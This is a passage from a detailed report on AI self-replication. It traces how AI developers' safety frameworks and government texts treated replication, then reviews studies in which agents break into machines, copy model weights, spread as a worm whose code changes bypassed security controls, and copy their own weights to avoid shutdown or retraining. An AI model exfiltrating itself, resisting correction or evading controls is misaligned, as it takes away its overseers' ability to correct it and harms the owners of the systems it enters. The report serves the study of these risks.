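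OpenAI set a far higher bar for replication than Anthropic did. Anthropic's trigger concerned simpler versions of the necessary skills, tested in a laboratory, whereas OpenAI's critical level described an agent that could support itself financially. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if it rated high or lower. A model that could replicate in the wild would have rated critical, so OpenAI would have had to stop development until it found safeguards that lowered the rating. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start dangerous tasks unless told to.

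Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Its researchers had used the term "self-proliferation" in a paper on dangerous capabilities that March, but the framework listed this ability under "autonomy". A model would reach the critical level if it could increase its capacity to act in the world by acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. This definition is close to the one from ARC Evals, but it doesn't include adapting to obstacles.

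DeepMind's trigger required less than the other two. If a model set off an early-warning test, the company would draw up a response plan, choosing from graded lists of security and deployment measures. The framework did not specify which measures a replicating model would need. DeepMind aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025, but it removed the autonomy level at that time.

### Three revisions in six months

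Anthropic revised its policy on 15 October 2024, DeepMind on 4 February 2025 and OpenAI on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would no longer move up a safety level automatically, but Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. The checkpoint covered software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, the same length as the tasks in the old threshold, and replication was mentioned only in passing. The policy also added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development.

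Anthropic loosened several other rules in the same revision, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It stopped committing to particular tests and would instead argue that its models were far enough from each threshold. It extended the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how big a margin should be.

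In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another of its 2023 commitments, which was to define each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic had expected to put models that could replicate in the real world at ASL-4, but after March it was no longer obliged to write that into a definition of the level.

DeepMind's February 2025 revision had no separate level for autonomy. It added a section on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model might deliberately undermine human control while appearing to cooperate. The levels in that section were based on "instrumental reasoning", which in practice meant whether a model understood its situation well enough, and was stealthy enough, to get around basic oversight. As a first response, DeepMind proposed automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The revision kept the thresholds for machine-learning research. A September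 2025 version put more emphasis on misaligned models that could speed up AI research, and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework split up the model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became one of three "tracked" categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Autonomous replication and adaptation, under that name, became a "research category". OpenAI sets thresholds and required safeguards for tracked categories, but for research categories it promises only to keep studying the threat and work on ways to measure it.

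OpenAI kept replication on a list of possible dangers without attaching precautions to it. Anthropic kept a trigger with mild consequences but changed what it covered. DeepMind moved from measuring whether a model could support copies of itself to measuring whether it could outwit the people monitoring it. These are different abilities, since an agent might be good at stealth but bad at earning money, or the reverse.

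### The reasons the companies gave

Anthropic moved away from the threshold mainly because it doubted the threat. It said it had originally wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", but now believed that these capabilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3 protection.

Anthropic was saying that modest replication skills weren't very dangerous, which is more or less what it had written in 2023, when it thought models at that level would be unlikely to survive outside. It did not say that more advanced replication skills would be harmless. If the threshold was too low, Anthropic could have raised it, and it had already sketched a higher one under ASL-4. It chose research automation instead, arguing that this could bring "rapid, unpredictable advances" faster than anyone could evaluate them, and might also give early warning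 that AI could automate research in other fields.

A second reason was the difficulty of measurement, though Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping fixed tests in general, not replication in particular. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be triggered well before a model reached the level that mattered. Anthropic's most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to practically approve each one beforehand.

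OpenAI gave criteria instead of an argument. It would track a category only if it could measure a plausible route to harm that was severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. Categories that did not yet meet these criteria were research categories. This leaves open whether OpenAI doubted the threat or its own ability to measure it. OpenAI's definition of the replication category gives a clue, because it covers only severe harm that a model could do without using abilities tracked elsewhere. A runaway agent that caused damage by hacking would come under cybersecurity. On this view, a replication threshold would add little to what the other categories already cover.

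DeepMind presented its new section as a way to deal with deceptive alignment, not as a criticism of the old autonomy level. The idea that the section was meant to replace that level is an inference from the two texts, though a fairly natural one.

METR, whose staff had invented the threshold and advised the companies, was also shifting its attention to AI research at about the same time.

The overlap argument is sound if replication was only a benchmark, because it makes sense to replace a benchmark with direct tests of the dangers themselves as those tests become available. But if replication was a threat model, with runaway copies a danger in their own right, tests of research and hacking cover only some of the ways an agent could keep itself running. A population of agents that supported itself through fraud and small contracts might do nothing the other categories track until it was already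 hard to remove. None of the three companies discussed this case at length in its framework.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It separated what it would do whatever other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

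The new table of thresholds has four rows. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, one concerns automated research, and none concerns replication.

The row on misalignment is the closest to the old threshold. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". This describes a saboteur inside a company or a government. It poorly fits a model that could keep itself running on rented servers but had no privileged position. The risk reports show the same shift, and the one Anthropic published in February 2026 puts the first threat from autonomy under the heading "Sabotage".

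Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated research met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research. A doubled pace means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a year before the acceleration, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

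This has been no easier to measure than replication. Anthropic revised its account of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In May, METR (2026) published a review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which had put the risk of catastrophe from research automation at very low. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but thought the report had not established it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

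By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and had reported signs that AI was speeding up its research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It still did not think it had reached the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

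METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A companion study's central estimate was that in October, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' study, as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

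Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for research automation. Unlike the results of a replication test, it is in one company's internal records, and the company has good commercial reasons to keep it private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

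### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 categories in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complied with new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra critical for cybersecurity, the first critical rating the company had given any model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That ability would help an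 agent with some of the harder parts of replication, such as taking over other people's hardware. OpenAI could give this rating and strengthen its safeguards without asking whether Astra could replicate, which is some evidence for the overlap argument.

Later in September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines, which the company was still working to codify in a framework.

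OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets separate precautions for research, use by staff and public release. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

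These measures address escape quite directly, and they apply whether or not a model has failed a test, which avoids the objection that a test might come too late. But a precaution that is always on gives no sign when it is no longer enough. Safety cases could fill that gap if OpenAI makes them binding and if they have to cover what a model could do after it escaped.

### Did the companies relax the line as models approached it?

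Critics noticed the first change at once. A commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about the October 2024 revision, found it unsettling that the company had changed the ASL-3 threshold so much without explaining why. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic had not committed to any particular action at the new checkpoint, and asked why it needed more flexibility when it presumably knew more about the risks than it had a year earlier.

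The complaint about the missing explanation is slightly unfair, because Anthropic did give a reason. But the company only stated what it now believed, without evidence or a threat analysis that anyone could examine. The criticism of the commitments is mostly right. "Additional evaluation" and faster preparation are actions, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to take them.

The timing partly supports the charge. Scores on UK AISI's replication tests were rising steeply in these years, so models were getting closer to the thresholds when the companies moved away from them. Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer a week after its October revision. OpenAI gave a model its first medium rating for autonomy in January 2025, revised its framework in April, and released its o3 model the day after that revision. But neither company had reported a model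 that crossed its old threshold. OpenAI's medium rating was two levels below critical, so the old threshold was not about to restrict the company in April 2025.

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Removing the replication trigger could therefore have delayed the extra security by about seven months at most.

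The revision of May 2025 is a better example for the critics, because Anthropic lowered a security standard when it was about to have to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect eight days before Opus 4 came out, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users getting round a model's safeguards than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

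A similar change took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date on which the August report assessed Anthropic's models. Anthropic specified that the research threshold would not count as crossed if the overall pace of AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. There is a sensible argument for this, since Anthropic wanted the threshold to detect progress that speeds itself up, and a steady pace is a reason to expect that pace to continue. Given METR's verdict, though, the change did not settle the matter.

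Anthropic probably didn't choose research automation as an easy threshold to stay under, since writing code and running experiments are among the things its models do best. Within two years, it was disputed whether they had crossed it. Critics have a stronger case that the consequences of crossing a threshold have weakened. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the research threshold makes an outside review compulsory if the risk report is heavily redacted. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, chiefly if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match, though it says it would consider pausing in other cases too.

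The timing of the revisions doesn't show why the companies made them. A company that honestly decided its threshold was too low would most likely do so when its models came near it, because that is when its staff would study the question properly. The direction of the revisions is a better reason to suspect convenience, since they mostly weakened the obligations that could stop a company from training or releasing a model. The companies have added more reporting and, in Anthropic's case, more outside scrutiny. These additions are valuable, and METR could not have challenged Anthropic's conclusion in November without them. But scrutiny only exposes problems and doesn't oblige the company to act on them, as the 2023 trigger did.

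### Government and international texts

Governments named self-replication slightly before the companies did. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included paying attention in their testing to whether models could copy themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests, including any on self-replication. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

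The language lasted longer outside the companies. In May 2024, ministers from more than two dozen countries met in Seoul and listed autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval among the ways a model might evade oversight and pose severe risks. Two months earlier, scientists in Beijing had proposed a red line on the same subject. The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act also mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models.

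The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to show developers how they can comply with the AI Act, still mentions self-replication. Signatories must always assess four kinds of systemic risk, including loss of control, and the code lists self-replication as a possible source of that risk. Developers should also consider a model's ability to self-replicate when they look for other risks. If a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control, the developer must report this as a serious incident.

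Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code, so they have agreed to consider autonomous replication even though their own frameworks no longer set a threshold for it. They handle the code's requirements in documents separate from those frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the code and with California's AI transparency law, while its Preparedness Framework keeps its own definitions of catastrophic risk. Anthropic likewise leaves legal requirements to separate compliance documents. California's law, passed in 2025, covers the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user but doesn't mention replication by name.

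None of these texts sets a level of replication ability at which a developer must take a specific action. Under the EU code, developers set and justify their own risk levels. The hard part of Wijk's proposal is deciding how much ability is too much, and the code leaves that decision to companies that have given up trying to define the level.

| Body | Date | Status of replication | What replaced it |
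|---|---|---|---|
| US government | July and October 2023 | Named in voluntary commitments, then in an executive order on reporting tests | No federal equivalent of the order after its repeal in January 2025 |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Trigger for ASL-3 at 50% success on the tasks | See the next two rows |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Replaced by a checkpoint for general autonomy | Threshold for research automation |
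| Anthropic | February 2026 | No threshold | Thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for research automation |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | One way to reach the critical level for model autonomy | See the next row |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Research category with no required precautions | Tracked category for AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical level under autonomy | See the next row |
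| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | No separate level | Levels for instrumental reasoning, with those for machine-learning research kept |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Named as a way to evade oversight | Not replaced |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Named as a source of loss of control, with no fixed threshold | Not replaced |

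## What tests of replication have shown

Researchers have tested whether AI models can replicate, and the results have changed quickly. In 2023, an agent running on GPT-4 could not get a fake login page online. By May 2026, an agent running on a model that anyone can download could break into a server, install a working copy of itself there and direct the copy to attack the next server.

The tests also changed, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Some covered separate skills, while others required the agent to make a complete copy but gave it a machine to put the copy on. In two of the best-known studies of 2026, some or all of the agents copied a model other than the one directing them.

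### Twelve tasks in 2023

OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to GPT-4 before its release, as part of a programme in which outside researchers looked for dangerous behaviour. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* compares an agent running on that early version with three others, two on the released version and one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Each agent attempted twelve tasks. Three were simple searches: finding a password in a file system, listing the most-read BBC articles, and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. In four others, the agent had to create a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service, count the dogs in a picture, or find the email addresses of a company's new employees. Three involved running AI systems: installing a small open-weight model on a rented server, writing a simple agent, and making an agent restart automatically after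 a crash. The two hardest, which ARC Evals considered nearly as difficult as ARA itself, were retraining a model to handle longer texts and using a deceptive email to get the password of a student who had agreed to take part.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they rarely recovered when something went wrong. In the deceptive email task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as its target, made a poor imitation of the university's login page, and then failed to sign up with a hosting company. A security check deterred it on one host's site, and it kept clicking the wrong part of the page on another.

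The Claude agent made a more basic mistake when it had to ensure that its own harness would restart after a crash. It guessed the harness's location incorrectly and wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong place. It then shut down the harness to test the script. The researchers had given it a simulated harness, but with a real one, the agent would have shut itself down with no way to restart.

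ARC Evals concluded that all four agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. The conclusion was sound because the agents failed tasks considerably easier than surviving in the real world, even with help from staff, who supplied account details for most of the tasks, corrected faults in the browsing tool, and overrode refusals by editing the model's text. They did this editing ten times in the deceptive email task.

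The scores are less useful for measuring small differences between agents. Each agent attempted each task once, at a setting that made its output as repeatable as possible, so it got no credit for a task it would have completed on a second attempt. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version, but some of that gap could be luck, because there were only twelve tasks and one attempt at each. No agent copied the model it was running on, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the models' weights.

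### Separate skills and complete copies

UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) also split replication into parts, but with many more tasks, which cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing the model on new hardware, and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

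That is a sensible rule for an early warning, since an agent that fails can often try again, but it makes the model look closer to replicating than it was. Suppose an agent has to get through one typical stage in each of the four areas and has a 50% chance of passing each stage in ten independent tries. Its chance on a single try is then about 6.7%, as under Anthropic's 2023 trigger. It would get through all four stages about 6% of the time with ten tries at each (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), but only about once in 50,000 attempts with one try at each. UK AISI scored the tasks separately and never had an agent go through the whole sequence, so the benchmark can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

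In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested the whole replication task at once. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they told 32 AI systems, each built on a different open-weight model, to replicate but gave them no procedure for doing so. Each system had to copy its model weights and agent program to another device, install whatever was missing there and start both. The copy had to respond to new queries and keep running without the original. Each system had ten trials.

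Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and all eleven copied their own weights. Larger models succeeded more often, with rates rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded at all. A 10% success rate in ten trials is a single success, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%, so the overall trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

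The researchers contrasted this result with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stronger models had completed only a few of the main sub-tasks. They suspected that the harness partly explained the difference, because the companies had not published enough detail about theirs for anyone to repeat the tests. The Fudan harness made the model explain the situation, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead before it acted.

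Another likely reason is that the Fudan agents already had access to the other device, so they didn't need to break in, rent a server or persuade anyone to give them one. Air and colleagues distinguish their own work from the Fudan study on this point. This is a fair objection to the claim that the Fudan systems had crossed a "red line", though the Fudan task was also stricter than installing somebody else's model, because the copy needed everything required to replicate again. The experiment showed that by early 2025 a mid-sized model could do the installation by itself, at least on a machine that its testers had prepared.

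### Breaking in, then copying

Palisade's May 2026 study, by Air and colleagues, also required the agent to break into another machine. Each of the main runs involved two simulated machines. The agent started on one, and the other ran a web application with a single, fairly easy security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details, copy a model and harness to the second machine, and get the copy to answer a question. This counted as a success whether or not the copy could go on to replicate.

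Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves. Excluding refusals, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs (29 of 36) and GPT-5.4 in 33% (12 of 36). If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 72% and 15%. When Qwen models tried to copy their own weights, the success rate was 19% for Qwen3.5-122B, 33% for a newer model with 27 billion parameters, and 13% and 0% for two versions with 35 billion.

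The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is clearly real with samples of this size, since their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 65% to 90% and 20% to 50%. The small Qwen model's apparent lead over the big one is much less certain, because their intervals overlap (22% to 47% and 10% to 33%).

The most informative comparison is between three generations of Claude Opus, released over nine months, because all three took the same test. The table shows how many runs reached each stage.

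| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights on the target | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model software started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered | 2 | 6 | 29 |

The rise from 6% to 81% came entirely from improvement in the steps after the break-in. Even the oldest of the three models took control of the target every time, but it usually failed to copy the weights, which were over a hundred gigabytes, onto it. The study is good evidence that models have become much better at installing other models, which is ordinary technical work that companies want them to do. It is almost no evidence of whether they have become better at hacking, because the targets were too easy to reveal a difference.

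When the open-weight models failed at the copying stage, it was usually because their context window (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once) filled up or a file transfer took too long. Better tools could fix both problems without improving the model. Refusals would also be a poor safeguard, because they varied by target. The same Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third.

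Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one version, the researchers saved a machine after a successful run and started the next attempt from there. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second-stage runs and 6% of third-stage runs. If those rates held in an unbroken sequence with no retries, it would complete all three stages about once in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

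The newer 27-billion-parameter model completed such a sequence on real rented machines. It began in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening after the first prompt. The researchers stopped it there, though the last copy was working and could have continued. One chain shows that unassisted replication over several generations is possible, but not that it is reliable. If its 33% success rate held at each of the three steps, the model would complete the chain about 4% of the time.

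Air and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the test considerably. The targets had no web application firewalls, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts. They stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and all had processors capable of running the model. The agent also did not have to work out which machine to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that an agent can reach and break into and that have suitable processors, but they did not test this.

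### A worm on a simulated company network

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that problem. The researchers built a network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices running many versions of Linux and Windows. The agent started on one compromised machine with no information about the rest. It ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that the researchers had not retrained and that was small enough for a single high-end processor. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

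On average, the worm identified the security flaw on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a new agent on 20.4, or 62% of the 33-machine network. In two runs it reached a seventh generation. The paper gives 73.8% as the share of the network the worm took over, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share it took over of the 31.3 machines where it had identified the flaw.

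Most individual attacks failed. The agent found the right flaw in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. It usually failed because it chose a reasonable approach but wrote faulty attack code. Once it had control, it started a working copy 88% of the time, so about 39% of attempts produced a new agent.

The worm spread as far as it did because other copies tried again where one had failed. If every attempt had the same independent 39% chance of success, five attempts would be enough to reach about 92% of machines. The worm reached only 62% in a week of attempts, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain difficult machines. Guan and colleagues report that such machines accumulated many failed attempts, and that the spread slowed as only they remained.

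The two studies seem to disagree about which step is hardest. Palisade's agents broke in easily but had difficulty copying themselves, while the reverse was true of the worm. Most of the difference comes from the targets and tools the researchers provided. Palisade used easy targets and general-purpose harnesses. Guan and colleagues used varied targets and, after their agent repeatedly failed at installation, built special tools that packaged the worm, installed the software it needed and launched the copy. The model had to step in only when those tools failed.

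The 88% figure also covers a smaller task than full replication, because a new copy in the main runs included the agent program but not the model behind it. The researchers had only 30 processors for all their parallel networks, so the copies sent their queries to a shared pool. Only five of the 33 machines represented hosts that could have run the model themselves. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm installed its own model and launched a complete copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. The researchers accept that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would have if it had started from one machine with its own model.

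The test machines also ran no antivirus software or other active defences, and each had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, partly to avoid building something that criminals could use, and they withheld much of its design for the same reason. With a means of hiding, the worm might have been more dangerous than the results suggest. But it overcame its low success rate by retrying persistently, and security software is designed to detect failed attacks. On a defended network, the retrying that the worm depended on would therefore have put it at risk of detection.

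### Unfamiliar hardware and somebody else's weights

In Anthropic's October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman examined whether agents could do without data-centre processors. They first tested only the step they considered least explored, which was getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device, where the right software may not exist or may not install. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to install Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on nine types of hardware ranging from a hobbyist's circuit board to a powerful gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight of them.

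The researchers then tested the whole sequence in an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices. According to the most detailed press account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), they put a first agent on one device and left it to find the others, gain access to them, transfer the files, start the model, check that it worked and launch the next agent. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, directed the agents, which reached all eight devices in four of the five runs and seven in the fifth.

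That is the highest success rate in any of these experiments, but the task was also among the easiest. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. All eight devices ran the same emulated system, so an agent that had solved the installation once had solved most of it for the others. The hardware test had more variety but didn't require the agent to break in or spread, so no agent in the study had to handle both challenges together.

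GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in these runs. It ran on a server elsewhere, and the weights that spread were again those of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference matters because Llama 3.1 8B had failed to copy itself in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, even though it already had access to the other machine. It was one of the 32 models tested there, and the smallest to succeed had about 14 billion parameters.

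Anthropic's model that could direct the spread was therefore too big for the devices, and the one that fitted on them wasn't capable of that task. In a further test, the researchers, rather than an agent, split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real television boxes and showed that such hardware can run a fairly capable model, though very slowly. A true replicator of this kind would need a single model that is both small and capable enough. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. They forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate.

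Palisade's results make this forecast more plausible. Its 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had already completed all the steps in sequence and copied its own weights, although it did so between servers with large processors and standard software. The 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 0% to 13% from one version to the next. But as of October, Anthropic had not shown a small model spreading itself across cheap devices, and extrapolating from other tests is weaker evidence than such a demonstration. Hintze's experiments, a month later, used models far too small to attack anything, and they concern inheritance more than escape.

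### Adapting to obstacles

ARC Evals included adaptation in its definition because it expected any fixed plan to fail in real environments. The agents of 2023 were worst at adapting, and some of the best evidence from the later experiments is about adaptation.

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on three targets whose flaws became public only in April and May 2026, after the model had finished training. The worm could look up published descriptions of the flaws while it worked, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A traditional worm could not have exploited these flaws unless its author rewrote it. Several times, the worm also changed its own code without being told to, after an attack or a copying attempt had failed. Some of these changes bypassed security controls on the machine it was running on. Because of this, the researchers kept every important safeguard outside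 the virtual machines and didn't rely on the worm's own logs to judge whether it had spread.

In some trials, the Fudan researchers left software off the destination machine, restricted the network or provided too little disk space. They report successful copies under these conditions. Some agents also shut down other programs that were hindering them. These were individual successes, so they show only that this kind of adaptation can happen.

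Anthropic measured more systematically how much agents improve when they inherit notes from earlier ones. When an agent got stuck installing a model, a harness called Memento started a new agent and gave it its predecessors' notes, error messages and failed strategies. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to its weights. Hintze had found that random changes to the weights brought little improvement over thousands of generations, so written notes look like a much quicker way for runaway copies to get better at surviving.

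Advice from a stronger model was less useful than notes. The researchers let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8 when it ran into trouble, but this did not help because the small model failed to produce useful questions. This is weak evidence against the idea that a few capable copies could easily improve the performance of many weaker ones. A stronger model that monitored the work directly, without waiting for questions, might do better.

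All these obstacles were technical, and an agent could tell within minutes or hours whether it had overcome them. Agents generally do best on problems like these. None of the experiments required an agent to find a new source of income after losing the old one, or to notice that someone was investigating it and change its behavior.

### Attempts that nobody asked for

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the agent to replicate. A smaller set of tests without that instruction showed that models' behavior depends heavily on the situation.

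In one of the Fudan scenarios, an agent working on an unrelated task found information that people intended to shut it down. In some trials it copied itself to another machine so that it could continue. Air and colleagues cite three other cases. One group put models in control of a server cluster under operational pressure, and more than half of the models attempted to replicate. Another found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. In the third case, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

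The control figure suggests that the model had very little general tendency to escape but developed one when it had a specific reason. This is consistent with UK AISI's finding of no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. However, none of these experiments gave the models anything close to the full task. Most of the tests that found an inclination to escape made escape easy, while the harder tests prompted the models to try it.

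### Parts that nobody has tested together

By 2026, AI agents had broken into machines, installed working models and produced several generations of copies in a single unassisted run. No published experiment described here also had agents earn money, pass identity checks or withstand a determined attempt to remove the copies.

How much the missing parts matter depends on how the agent gets its hardware. An agent that rents servers has to earn money and satisfy the provider's checks, and the evidence that agents can do both is weak. ARC Evals' agents often failed to open online accounts. When one met a test designed to block bots, a staff member ended the browsing session, and the agent tried other approaches but did not complete the task. *RepliBench* covered obtaining resources only as a separate skill. In METR's money-making test, even the far stronger Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing.

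An agent that steals its hardware can skip both steps, so the lack of income in the experiments is not a serious omission for this route, which Palisade, Anthropic, and Guan and colleagues all tested. The agent would have to find suitable machines among many unsuitable ones, get past real defences, and stay on the machines after their owners noticed. The longest of these experiments lasted a week, and nobody tried to stop the worm. The Fudan researchers told some agents to avoid being shut down and report successes, but this is very different from evading a security team that is searching a network.

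Multiplying the success rates from separate tests would not give a reliable estimate of overall success, because the parts affect one another, often for the worse. Repeated attacks raise the chance of breaking in but also the chance of detection. A larger model is better at hacking and installation, but it takes longer to transfer and fits on fewer machines. Some combinations could help the agent, since one that has stolen a company's passwords may not need to break into the company's other machines. Only a test that includes active defenders could show which effects are stronger. Researchers could run one safely on an isolated network like the one Guan and colleagues built, with a human security team or defensive AI agents on the other side.

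In the table, "separately" means researchers tested a part on its own or in different trials from the main replication runs.

| Study | Earning money and passing identity checks | Breaking in | Installing, and whose weights | Persisting against defenders | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) | Opening accounts in a few tasks; no earning | Deceptive email, separately | Another model, separately | No; only restarting after a crash, separately | Within each task, mostly without success |
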